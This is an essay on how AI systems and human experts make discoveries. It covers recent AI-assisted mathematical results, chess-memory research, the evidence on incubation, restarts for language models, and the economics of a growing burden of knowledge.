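Another mathematical record was broken in August 2026, in a very different way. An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Starting from a point on the curve whose coordinates are fractions, one can find more such points by drawing lines through those already found. The curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the points in its infinite families. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a maximum rank.

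In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. Bischoff's *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell then used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days. Alpöge and Howell know the field well, but their prompt was relatively simple. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November people using AI had found thousands more curves at those ranks, and searchers had found three of rank at least 32.

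All of the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006. He found that slicing a certain surface in the right way produces curves with unusually high ranks. One of the searchers, Samuel Li, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves. Li also found several more surfaces that work, when for decades Elkies's had been the only useful one, so the search has not been purely mechanical. Even so, another searcher, Lewis Combes, sees no hint that anyone has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks, according to Quanta Magazine.

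The elliptic-curve search made far more attempts than the zeta run, but it relied more on an existing human method. The zeta run's 650 failed ideas and 60 subagent assignments add up to about 700 attempts, or less than 10 bits of search. A search that short could succeed only because Claude's prior was good enough that some of those attempts were worth trying.

### More attempts and wider reading

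AI systems differ most obviously from human scientists in the number of attempts they make. A mathematician who wrote a new priority rule every ten minutes would need more than 80 working years to match FunSearch's million samples.

A human research group could also try sixty lines of attack, but failure sets people back more than it does Claude. Scientific American notes that most serious mathematicians would regard working on the Riemann hypothesis as a waste of their time. This caution is partly a response to a human limit, because a career has room for only a few long failures, whereas Claude could work through 650 failed ideas.

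Breadth of reading also matters. In one night and morning, Claude's subagents combined a 1944 theory of operators, a matrix inequality by John von Neumann, and half a century of work on the zeta function. Some mathematicians know all of these, but a model can start every subagent with the same broad knowledge.

Machines are also beginning to make some of the choices that BACON's makers had to make for it. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a topic, sometimes as broad as a whole field, along with papers and computing tools but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had chosen questions and produced more results than the two researchers could review in months. The results the researchers had checked contained no major scientific error, though some of the rest may be wrong or already known.

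None of these systems considered more than a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Even 10¹⁹ curves is only about half the number of possible rules over six yes/no properties, and there are infinitely many elliptic curves. Systems that can make far more attempts than people can therefore still need guidance. That guidance has changed from three rules that a programmer typed into BACON to whatever a language model has learned from human code and mathematics.

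## Expert intuition as learned recognition

Both language models and human experts with a hunch can propose a promising approach without any record of where the idea came from. Herbert Simon wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, something in the situation calls up a pattern from the expert's memory, which provides the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman was known for studying bad intuitions and Klein for studying good ones.

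If Simon was right, an AI that does research needs a large store of patterns and a quick way to match them to new problems, rather than a special faculty of intuition.

### What chess masters remember

Most of the evidence comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how masters and weaker players choose a move. Masters considered better moves, but they did not consider more moves or look further ahead. After seeing a board for five seconds or less, they could also typically put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back in the right places from memory.

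Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After one look at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master's advantage disappeared. That advantage evidently came from seeing familiar groups of pieces where the beginner saw separate ones, rather than from a better memory in general.

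In a further test with nine new positions, the master recognised four and recalled 83% of their pieces, only slightly more than the 79% recalled from the other five. Remembering whole games therefore can't fully explain the master's recall.

To find the groups, or chunks, Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying a board that stayed in view. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, so a longer pause probably marks the boundary between two chunks. Pieces in the same chunk tended to be related; for instance, one defended the other. Someone who can keep only five chunks in mind can remember 20 to 25 pieces if each chunk contains four or five.

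Chase and Simon tested only three players, and their result for random boards turned out to be partly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) compared 13 experiments. In all but Chase and Simon's, the strongest group remembered more of the random boards than the weakest group. The difference is small, about one piece for every 400 points of Elo rating. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. On real positions, the same lead is worth about five pieces.

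The correction supports the recognition theory, because a player who has stored more chunks will find more of them on a random board by chance. The result is harder to explain if masters do better because they understand positions more deeply, since a random board has nothing deeper to understand.

Gobet and Simon made a larger change to the theory in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*. They showed 20 players positions for one to sixty seconds, and masters remembered about 70% of a real position after a single second. Small chunks can't easily account for that. They proposed that masters also have *templates*, larger patterns of perhaps a dozen pieces with slots for the details that vary from game to game. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, while learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. When they switched off the slots in their computer model of a master, its recall after ten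 seconds fell from 84% to 64.5%. The human masters scored between about 85% and nearly 100%.

Nobody knows how many patterns a chess master has stored. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, trace the often-cited figure of 50,000 to an estimate that ranged from 10,000 to 100,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that the number could be fewer than 25,000, since one chunk might represent the same pattern in either colour and in several parts of the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this with mirror images of real positions, which keep the same attacks and defences but move them to other squares. Players remembered the mirrored boards less well, which suggests that chunks store exact locations and mostly cannot be reused as Holding proposed. The later model needed 300,000 chunks to perform roughly like a master. Each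 of these figures depends on the assumptions of the model used to produce it.

### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about experts' intuitions but agreed on two conditions for trusting them. The environment must be regular enough that some cues indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who make long-range political forecasts fail the first condition, and in a study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

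Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true. He presumably felt very sure of his hunches, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

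Scientists meet the two conditions in only some parts of their work. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found genuine expertise among physicists, mathematicians and astronomers. But in Kahneman's first study with Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two textbook authors, misjudged how many participants an experiment needed when they relied on intuition.

Nature is as regular at the frontier as anywhere else, though cues that worked on familiar problems may not carry over to new ones. The lack of quick, plentiful feedback is a bigger difficulty. A mathematician can try several small steps in a day and soon learn which fail. A scientist who starts a major project every two years will see the outcome of about 20 in a career, and luck will affect many of them. This may help explain Simonton's finding that scientists' proportion of successes doesn't reliably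 rise with experience. A chemist's hunch about whether a reaction will work therefore deserves more trust than their hunch about which field will matter in twenty years.

### Recognition and search in chess programs

Experts need recognition because they can't examine every possibility in the time they have. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so checking every move and every reply means looking at about 900 positions. IBM, which built the chess computer Deep Blue, estimated that the world champion Garry Kasparov could examine up to three positions a second. At that rate, a player with one minute to think can examine at most 180 of the 900 and has to recognize which ones to skip.

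Chess also offers an unusually good machine test, because programs have played at a high level with very different mixtures of recognition and search.

| Player | Positions a second | Positions in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov | Up to 3 | Up to 180 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | 80,000 | 4.8 million |
| Stockfish (2016 version) | 70 million | 4.2 billion |
| Deep Blue (1996 version) | 50 to 100 million | 3 to 6 billion |

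Kasparov won his match against this version of Deep Blue, and a faster version beat him the following year. Deep Blue and the 2016 Stockfish scored positions using rules that people had written and tuned, such as rules for how much a knight is worth or how safe a king is. A machine can therefore play chess at the highest level without learning the game's patterns from experience. These programs still needed guidance, which people supplied, and enormous speed made up for how crude that guidance was.

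AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, relies more on recognition. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The search concentrates on moves that have a high probability and lead to good estimates, but it also explores some moves it has rarely tried. AlphaZero trained only on games against itself, adjusting the network to predict the winner and to match the moves the search had ended up favouring. The network thus learned to suggest immediately moves that would otherwise have had to be found by search.

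In 100 games at a minute a move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72. It examined about one position for every 875 that Stockfish did, a reduction of nearly 10 bits of search. Running a large neural network on one position takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's rules, so AlphaZero didn't necessarily do less computation. But the result shows that even a machine that isn't limited to human speed can benefit from recognising which moves are worth examining.

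Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search. They had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network of the kind used in language models to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to rate each legal move once and chooses the highest-rated.

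The network reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Memorising positions can't explain these results, since almost every game soon reaches a position outside the training data, which contained only 1.33% of the puzzle positions. A later network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) handles positions that seem to call for long-range planning. It can recognise a fortress, a defensive set-up that a stronger opponent can't break down, and it finds a famous king march from one of Nigel Short's games.

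Search still helps. Against other programs, the network built by Ruoss and colleagues was rated only 2299. In their tournament, the network from the program Leela Chess Zero was rated 2418 on its own and 2858 when it could search 400 lines of play before each move. With a 440-point lead, the version with search should take about 93% of the points in a match between the two.

The searchless network's intuition also comes from search, because producing its training data took the equivalent of 24 years of Stockfish's time on one processor. Chase and Simon likewise thought that a chess master sees at a glance what once took slow, deliberate reasoning. In both cases, recognition makes the results of earlier search available quickly. Intuition puts good candidates first, which helps any player who can't examine everything. Humans do this by keeping three or four chunks in mind, which the programs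 don't need to do.

### Judging research ideas

Science has no equivalent of Stockfish to score each idea, so a machine's judgement is harder to train or test than in chess. Published results are the nearest substitute. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of a study's abstract, one genuine and one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models averaged 81% correct and the 171 human experts 63%. However, a model can do well on such a test by favouring whatever resembles earlier findings, which would lead it to misjudge surprising results that are true.

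In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested a task closer to choosing a project. They took pairs of ideas for improving AI systems from recent papers and asked human experts and AI models which idea had performed better in experiments. On questions about language processing, 25 experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Neither was OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, even when it could look up papers. But when the team trained another model on 6,000 pairs with known outcomes and let it search the literature, it scored 64% on the questions the experts answered and 77% on the full test.

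The percentages will soon be out of date, but the contrast between the two models is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Training on a great deal of writing about research did not teach o3 to predict which ideas would work, but the other model learned to do so through practice with feedback. The condition seems to come from the problem rather than from human psychology. A machine may meet it sooner than a person, since it can learn from thousands of outcomes in less time than a person needs to see twenty, but only in fields where someone has recorded the failures as well as the successes.

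First impressions of an idea can be badly wrong. Chenglei Si and colleagues found that reviewers rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. In a follow-up study reported in 2025, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas. The scores of the model's ideas then fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

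Judgement can fail badly when nobody has had relevant practice, as a case from November 2026 shows. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude put the chance of such an effort to prove the hypothesis succeeding within 40 days at 0.05%, and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters were not much better. Just before the announcement, those on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035.

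### How Claude and Alpöge found the Riemann proof

The way Alpöge and Claude found the proof is better evidence of how a machine's judgement works within a project. Alpöge described the process in the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length.

Mathematicians had long known that a version of the hypothesis is true for function fields, number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If each solution is a tenfold zero of the polynomial, there can be at most ten. The proof depends on this repetition, called *multiplicity*. Detecting it normally requires differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number,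 so the argument is hard to transfer to the original hypothesis.

Alpöge had planned since student days to attempt the problem eventually, and had tried to learn every tool that might be relevant. The preparation seems to have mattered, since Alpöge recalls seeing at once that an argument OpenAI had published was Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. The announcement's timeline runs from OpenAI's work on 6 October 2026 to the proof on 16 November.

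Alpöge then worked with Claude on a simplified problem in which two quite different ideas could be combined, and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there Claude increasingly took the lead. They were considering replacing multiplicity with theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain would substitute for one more repetition of a zero. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and then added, "what else could it be?"

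There were tens of such moments. Alpöge admits to little mastery of some of the theory involved and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

On this account, both Alpöge and Claude supplied intuition. Alpöge recognised which older argument the problem resembled and where to look for a counterpart, and Claude saw how to make the comparison work. Claude's part took more than calculation, because no standard procedure would have determined how long the chain should be.

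The account doesn't show that a person had to choose the analogy. Only an attempt without Alpöge could test that. Claude reached its two-thirds result in August without a mathematician's guidance, though that result was much smaller. The announcement also doesn't show that the analogy was purely human, since OpenAI's work helped prompt it.

The announcement is far better evidence than Kekulé's speech. Alpöge wrote it within days, and Claude compiled the timeline after a search. But it is still one participant's account, and Nisbett and Wilson's work gives reason to doubt anyone's report of where an idea came from. Alpöge also warns that the descriptions of the parts in which Claude was the expert paraphrase a machine-written summary and may not make sense. The computer-checked proof confirms the mathematics but can't show who had which idea.

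### Are breakthroughs more than recognition?

*Artificial intelligence for science* argues that choosing what to search is the harder part of discovery. This argument is also an objection to treating discovery as recognition. On this view, Einstein had formulated a better problem than his colleagues, but his brain was no better than theirs at recognising patterns.

Lavoisier's work on oxygen is its most detailed example. Chemists already weighed solids and liquids before and after a reaction, but they didn't routinely measure the surrounding air, so their totals seldom balanced. Lavoisier treated air as a possible ingredient, tracked it through many reactions, and tested each explanation by whether the weights balanced. When some results still didn't fit, he concluded that there were several kinds of air with different densities, which led to new equipment for measuring them. He couldn't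 have recognised oxygen from memory, because no chemist yet had the concept.

Kahneman and Klein would reply that creative intuition also depends on patterns in memory, but ones that few people find. In their example, few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but nearly everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. Claude's √*X* seems to have been like this for Alpöge, surprising at first and then hard to imagine otherwise.

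This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to test. In chess, the theory makes the risky prediction that masters will lose most of their advantage when the pieces are arranged at random, and experiments have largely confirmed it. For breakthroughs, nobody has said which patterns a discoverer should have stored or what would count as the equivalent of a random board, so one can always claim afterwards that some pattern was there.

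Recognition may explain why Lavoisier thought of balancing the weights, since chemists already had the general idea that matter is conserved. But it doesn't explain why he kept changing the question when the answers didn't fit. That took deliberate work over a long series of experiments, much like Krebs's pursuit of surprising results. The objection is right that breakthroughs take more than recognition, but they don't necessarily take a deeper kind of intuition.

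*Artificial intelligence for science* concluded in 2024 that reformulating problems was beyond the algorithms of the time, even at the level expected of a graduate student. Machines have since done some of this. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents chose their own research questions, and one of Claude's subagents rescued a failed plan for the zeta function. Neither case is close in scale to Lavoisier's revision of chemistry. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't show whether a machine could do something that large, because Bernhard Riemann had already posed the problem.

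## Incubation and the value of a break

Recognition explains how an expert can see an answer at a glance, but some of the most famous insights came to people who weren't working on the problem at the time. Henri Poincaré described several of his own in a 1908 lecture to psychologists in Paris, which Hadamard (1945) quotes at length in *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field*.

Poincaré had spent two weeks trying to prove that functions of a certain kind could not exist. One evening he drank black coffee, lay awake while ideas collided in his head, and found a class of them, the Fuchsian functions. He then left home on a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He carried on with his conversation, felt "a perfect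 certainty", and checked the result when he got home. Another idea came on a seaside walk, after he had given up on some arithmetic problems that seemed unrelated to the functions, and a third came during his army service.

In 1926 Graham Wallas, an English political scientist, divided such discoveries into four stages: preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. Hadamard adopted Wallas's terms and looked for more cases. He found two earlier surveys of mathematicians inadequate because hardly any eminent ones had replied and nobody had asked about failures. He relied instead on Poincaré, on letters from colleagues, and on his own experience of waking at a sudden noise with the solution to a problem he had long worked on. Liljedahl (2004) repeated the exercise in *Mathematical Discovery* and largely confirmed Hadamard's findings.

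Many mathematicians evidently have these experiences, but that doesn't show that the break produced the idea. Poincaré gave his lecture nearly thirty years after the omnibus ride, and mathematicians have little reason to remember breaks when no idea came to them.

### Four explanations

Poincaré's own explanation was unconscious work. He thought his mind had kept combining ideas without his knowledge, and that his sense of mathematical beauty determined which combinations reached consciousness. If he was right, more time away should help even when nothing else changes.

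Others think a break helps people forget a wrong approach. A fixated person keeps returning to an unhelpful idea because it is already in mind, and the idea fades with time. If this is right, people who started with a wrong approach should gain the most from a break.

People may also come across useful cues by chance during a break. According to legend, Archimedes saw how to measure the volume of a crown when his bathwater rose. If this is how breaks help, they should do so only when the surroundings contain something relevant and the person knows the problem well enough to notice it.

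In 1966 Herbert Simon proposed a more selective kind of forgetting. In his account, people keep their current plan in short-term memory but store what they learn about the problem in long-term memory. During a break they forget the plan and keep the facts, so they can make a new plan with better information. A break that comes too early should help little, because they have learned few facts by then.

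Hadamard accepted that forgetting could explain a solution found by fresh work after months away. He rejected that explanation for Poincaré's omnibus idea, because Poincaré was chatting at the time and the idea took less than a second. But Kaplan and Davidson (1989) point out in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects* that people are never aware of how they retrieve something from memory. An idea could therefore surface suddenly, much as a forgotten name does, without hours of unconscious work.

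People may keep working on a problem during what seems to be a break. Kaplan and Davidson quote the chemist J. E. Teeple, who used to have revelations while reading detective stories on trains. He once checked the time and found he had been looking at the same page for about 45 minutes. He had presumably been working on the problem and then forgotten doing so.

### How much a break helps

In a typical experiment, some people work on a puzzle without stopping while others take a break and return to it. Kaplan and Davidson found 17 experiments on incubation, 11 of which showed that a break helped in at least some conditions. Other researchers could not reproduce several of the results. In 1969 Roy Dreistadt asked people to divide an L-shaped farm into four pieces of the same size and shape. Of those who had a break and pictures hinting at the answer, 70% succeeded, compared with 10% of those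 who had neither. When Robert Olton and David Johnson repeated the experiment in 1976, 38% of those who had both succeeded, compared with 56% of those who had neither.

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled 117 studies and found that taking a break improved performance by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who took a break would therefore outscore one who didn't about 58% of the time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, analyzed 52 studies and found a benefit of 0.39 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 61% of the time. Both estimates may be somewhat too high, since studies that find nothing are harder to publish.

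Sio and Ormerod found larger benefits from a break for tasks with many possible answers, such as listing uses for an object, than for puzzles with a single solution. Longer preparation increased the benefit, as Simon's account predicts, and a demanding task during the break reduced it. For word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest, which is hard to explain if people are only recovering from fatigue. Liu and colleagues found no effect of how demanding the break was, so whether this matters remains unsettled.

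A 1971 experiment by Jeanne Silveira supports Simon more directly. People had to join four chains of three links into a loop for a total of 15 cents, at 2 cents to open a link and 3 cents to close one. The solution is to take one chain apart completely. People who worked for 13 minutes and then took a break of three and a half hours did better than those who worked straight through. Stopping after 3 minutes didn't help, and neither did a half-hour break. However, Olton could not reproduce this result either.

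### Testing the explanations

In *Incubation effects*, Smith and Blankenship (1989) deliberately induced fixation by giving people picture-word puzzles, some with misleading clues. The groups that forgot more of the misleading clues also gained more from a delay. This is only a correlation, but a later experiment comes closer to separating the explanations.

In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda (2019) asked students for a word that goes with three others, such as "luck", "belly" and "pie" (the answer is "pot"). The students had first memorised misleading partners for these words, such as "fortune", "fat" and "chart", along with a photograph of a place, and the same photograph appeared behind the puzzle. In the first experiment they solved 42% of the puzzles, whereas people normally solve about 60%. They then tried each puzzle again, either within seconds or after two to three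 minutes, with the old photograph or a new one.

After the delay, the students solved more of the puzzles they had missed, and they solved even more when the photograph was new. Unconscious work can't explain the added benefit of a new photograph, because the delay was equally long with either photograph. The photographs also contained no obvious hints. But this added benefit was small, and the evidence that it required a delay became statistically significant only when Smith and Beda combined two experiments with 266 students in all.

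A break can help even when it adds no extra time. In *Alternating Incubation Effects in the Generation of Category Exemplars*, Smith, Gerkens and Angello gave students three minutes for each of two lists. Students who switched lists every minute named about 21 heavy things, while those who finished one list before starting the other named about 16. Switching did not help students name more birds. If it helped simply because earlier ideas faded during the minute away, it should have helped with birds too. Smith and colleagues suggest that people return to a loose category like "heavy things" with a slightly different idea of what belongs in it, so they look for different examples.

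There is also evidence that chance cues help. In a 1964 experiment by Sarnoff, Martha and Edward Mednick, people solved more of the puzzles they had previously failed if the answers had come up in an apparently unrelated task. None of them reported noticing the connection.

The case for unconscious work is weaker. In 2012 Benjamin Baird and colleagues reported that people had more creative ideas after an easy task that let their minds wander. A 2024 replication attempt with 443 participants found no evidence for this, according to the study's entry in FORRT's replication database, *Inspired by Distraction*. *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan, 2025) found that people whose minds wandered more during a ten-minute break improved more at writing stories, but those people may have differed in other ways. In *The role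 of attention for insight problem solving* (2020), people who thought more often about unsolved puzzles during a short break did not solve more of them.

### Sleep

The mathematicians in Hadamard's book gave little evidence that unconscious work happens during sleep. Most of the 69 who answered a question about mathematical dreams had never had one. The best story came from Leonard Dickson, whose mother had once talked through the solution to a geometry problem in her sleep. Her sister wrote it down and had the right answer in class the next day, but Dickson's mother did not.

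In the best-known experiment, Wagner, Gais and colleagues trained people on a tedious number task with a hidden shortcut (*Sleep inspires insight*, 2004). Eight hours later, about 60% of those who had slept found the shortcut, compared with 22% of those who had stayed awake, according to The Independent. People who stayed awake during the day did no better than those who stayed awake at night, so tiredness doesn't explain the gap. Sleep made no difference to people who had not trained first.

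Later studies disagreed about whether sleep helps. Löwe and colleagues (2025) expected a light doze during a nap to help people find a hidden strategy and slightly deeper sleep to make it harder, but the deeper sleepers did best. Neuroscience News reports that in the study of 90 people, 85.7% of those who reached the deeper stage found the strategy, compared with 55.5% of those who stayed awake. The researchers could not assign people to deeper or lighter sleep, so the groups may have differed from the start.

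These experiments suggest that sleep can help people find a pattern in something they have practised. They are weaker evidence about Poincaré's problem, because the participants were not stuck. They were doing the task correctly but had missed a quicker way.

### Restarts and fresh contexts

If someone stops an ordinary language model halfway through a problem and returns hours later, the model and its context are exactly as they were. Since the pause itself can't help the model, the question is whether the model needs what a break does for people.

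Computer scientists use a method called a random restart, which does part of what a break does. Suppose a program makes some random choices early on, and one run in ten finishes in a minute while the others take 1,000 minutes. If the program lets every run finish, it needs about 900 minutes on average. If it gives up after each minute and starts again with new random choices, it needs about 10. Run times in real programs can be almost this uneven. In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (1998), Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and Henry Kautz found that restarts could speed up some scheduling and planning programs by orders of magnitude.

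Restarts help when the longer a program has run, the less likely it is to finish soon. They make no difference if the chance of success is the same every minute, and they hurt if the program is making steady progress, because a calculation that always takes ten minutes will never finish if it restarts every five. One of the experiments that Kaplan and Davidson review found a similar pattern in people. Those who scored low on a test of seeing new uses for objects solved a puzzle better with a break, while high scorers did better without one, perhaps because the break interrupted an orderly search.

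The need to abandon a failing approach therefore passes the problem test wherever early choices can trap a search and the searcher can't quickly tell which ones were bad. Waiting for the approach to fade from memory makes up for a human limit, because people can't forget at will and a program can delete what it has stored.

Language models do get stuck in this way, because what they have already written influences what they write next. *Individual and Group Performance on Insight Problems* raises the possibility that groups of people find fixation harder to escape because they remember more than individuals do. A context window that preserves every failed attempt could have the same drawback. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models the details of a task either all at once or spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on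 average when the details were spread out, partly because the models settled on an answer too early and then relied on it. When the researchers put the same details in one new message, the models recovered most of the loss.

The new message kept the facts and dropped the failed attempts, which is very close to what Simon thought a break does for people. FunSearch does something similar when it restarts its worst groups of programs from better ones. In Claude's work on the zeta function, the subagent E2 also started with an earlier subagent's useful observation but without that subagent's failed construction. Nobody tested whether this mattered, and the earlier subagent might have done just as well.

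Machines can also start new attempts without waiting for the first to fail. If 44 copies of the program in the example run at once, there is a 99% chance that at least one finishes within a minute. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues found that one model solved 15.9% of a set of software problems when given one attempt at each, and 56% when given 250. Getting 250 independent attempts from humans would require 250 people who had not discussed the problem with each other.

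Neither method removes a bias that every copy of the model shares. A different model, a new tool or an unfamiliar paper might help more, just as a new photograph helped Smith and Beda's students more than a delay alone.

There seems to be little evidence on how best to restart a model on a research problem that takes days. A good experiment would stop many copies of a model at the same point and give each the same amount of further computation. Some would continue, some would start again without notes, and some would start again with notes on what they had learned. Simon's account predicts that the last group would do best, but notes can carry a mistaken assumption into the new attempt.

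### Thinking between tasks

If Poincaré was right about unconscious work, his brain kept working on a problem while his attention was elsewhere. People can consciously attend to only one hard problem at a time, and unconscious work would be a way around that limit. A machine could keep working on the problem directly instead.

Computation between tasks can still be useful because of when it happens. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues let a language model study the background to a mathematics problem before it saw the question. On two sets of problems, the model then needed about a fifth as much computation to answer equally well. The early work also takes computation, so the method saves most when several questions share the same background, and it works best when the question is easy to predict. Like a night's sleep in Wagner and colleagues' experiment,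 the method makes use of earlier material, but the gain comes from preparation and is not evidence of a sudden insight.

Chance cues give a machine a better reason to return to old problems. It can search the literature on purpose instead of waiting for a cue, but it can't find a result that nobody has published yet. A new argument from OpenAI, for example, helped prompt Levent Alpöge's approach to the Riemann hypothesis. In a field where knowledge keeps growing, any researcher, human or machine, needs to look at unsolved problems again when relevant results appear, and taking a break is only one way to do that.

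In the 2025 essay *LLM Daydreaming*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes something closer to Poincaré's idea. An idle system would repeatedly take two facts from its memory and prompt a language model to look for an interesting connection. A second model would judge the results and save the good ones. This could find connections that nobody had thought to ask about, which extra time on an assigned problem would not do. But the essay includes no experiment to show that the method leads to discoveries.

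The method would also take a lot of computation, because most pairs lead nowhere. A memory of a million facts contains about 500 billion pairs, so the method depends heavily on how well the system chooses and judges them. Poincaré trusted his sense of beauty to do this. A machine that judged ideas by first impressions would probably let through many bad ones, since reviewers in Chenglei Si's study were impressed by a language model's ideas until other researchers tried them out.

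## The burden of knowledge and specialisation

New results give researchers reasons to return to old problems, but they also add to what newcomers must learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this extra learning the *burden of knowledge* in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2005; journal version 2009). He uses it to explain why inventors start later, specialise more and work in larger teams than they used to.

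### Jones's model of inventors

An education, unlike a factory, cannot be inherited. Each person learns at a limited rate, can hold only so much knowledge, and eventually dies. As the knowledge in a field grows, newcomers can study for longer, or learn a smaller part of it and rely on colleagues for the rest.

In Jones's model, all knowledge lies around a circle, with electronics on one stretch, for example, and biochemistry on another. Each inventor chooses a stretch and learns everything known there, so the amount to learn is the length of the stretch times the depth of knowledge. Ideas arrive at random, and some need expertise from outside the inventor's stretch. Suppose each inventor can master half the circle. An idea that needs 60% of the circle then needs two people. If knowledge becomes twice as deep and people study no more than before, each masters a quarter of the circle, and the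 same idea needs three people.

The model also predicts, less obviously, that people in deep fields don't study for longer than people in shallow ones. If one field offered a better return on education, people would crowd into it until the advantage disappeared. Researchers in deep fields should therefore be more specialised and work in larger teams, but start their careers no later than those in shallow fields.

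Jones tested the model on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999.

| | Change over time | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Up about 0.6 years a decade | About 29 in 30 of 36 fields |
| Inventors per patent | From 1.70 to 2.25 | From 1.41 for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs |
| Specialisation | Up about 6% a decade | Greater where a patent builds on more earlier patents |

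The trends together are better evidence of a growing burden of knowledge than any one of them alone. If inventors were specialising while the amount to learn stayed the same, they should have needed less education and started younger, but they started older.

Some of the measurements are rough. Jones inferred specialisation from how rarely solo inventors switched fields between patents. He found birth dates for only about 7.5% of US inventors, mostly people who had not signed over their patent rights to an employer. He also counted only those whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which keeps the average age at first patent close to 30 in any field. Other age ranges gave similar results across fields, but the agreement is less striking than the table suggests.

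The average age at which Nobel laureates and famous inventors did their best-known work also rose by about six years over the twentieth century. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones estimated that such people became active in research at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000, and that they did not make up for the later start by being more productive in old age.

Teams have grown in science as well. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi reported, from nearly 20 million papers, that the average number of authors per paper in science and engineering rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment might explain this growth in particle physics, but it can't explain it in mathematics, where the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%. Cheaper travel and communication might explain the rise in mathematics, so the growth of teams does not by itself show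 that knowledge has become a heavier burden.

### Harder to learn or harder to find?

By one common measure, the growth that research produces divided by the number of researchers, research has become much less productive. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (a different Jones), John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimate that research productivity across the US economy halves every 13 years (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2018). At that rate, keeping growth steady requires 32 times as much research effort after 65 years.

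The measure counts percentage growth, so helping to double a billion transistors counts no more than helping to double a thousand. Poor institutions could also be wasting some of the extra effort. But if the decline is real, the two main explanations are the burden of knowledge and what economists call *fishing out*, which means that people made the easier discoveries first.

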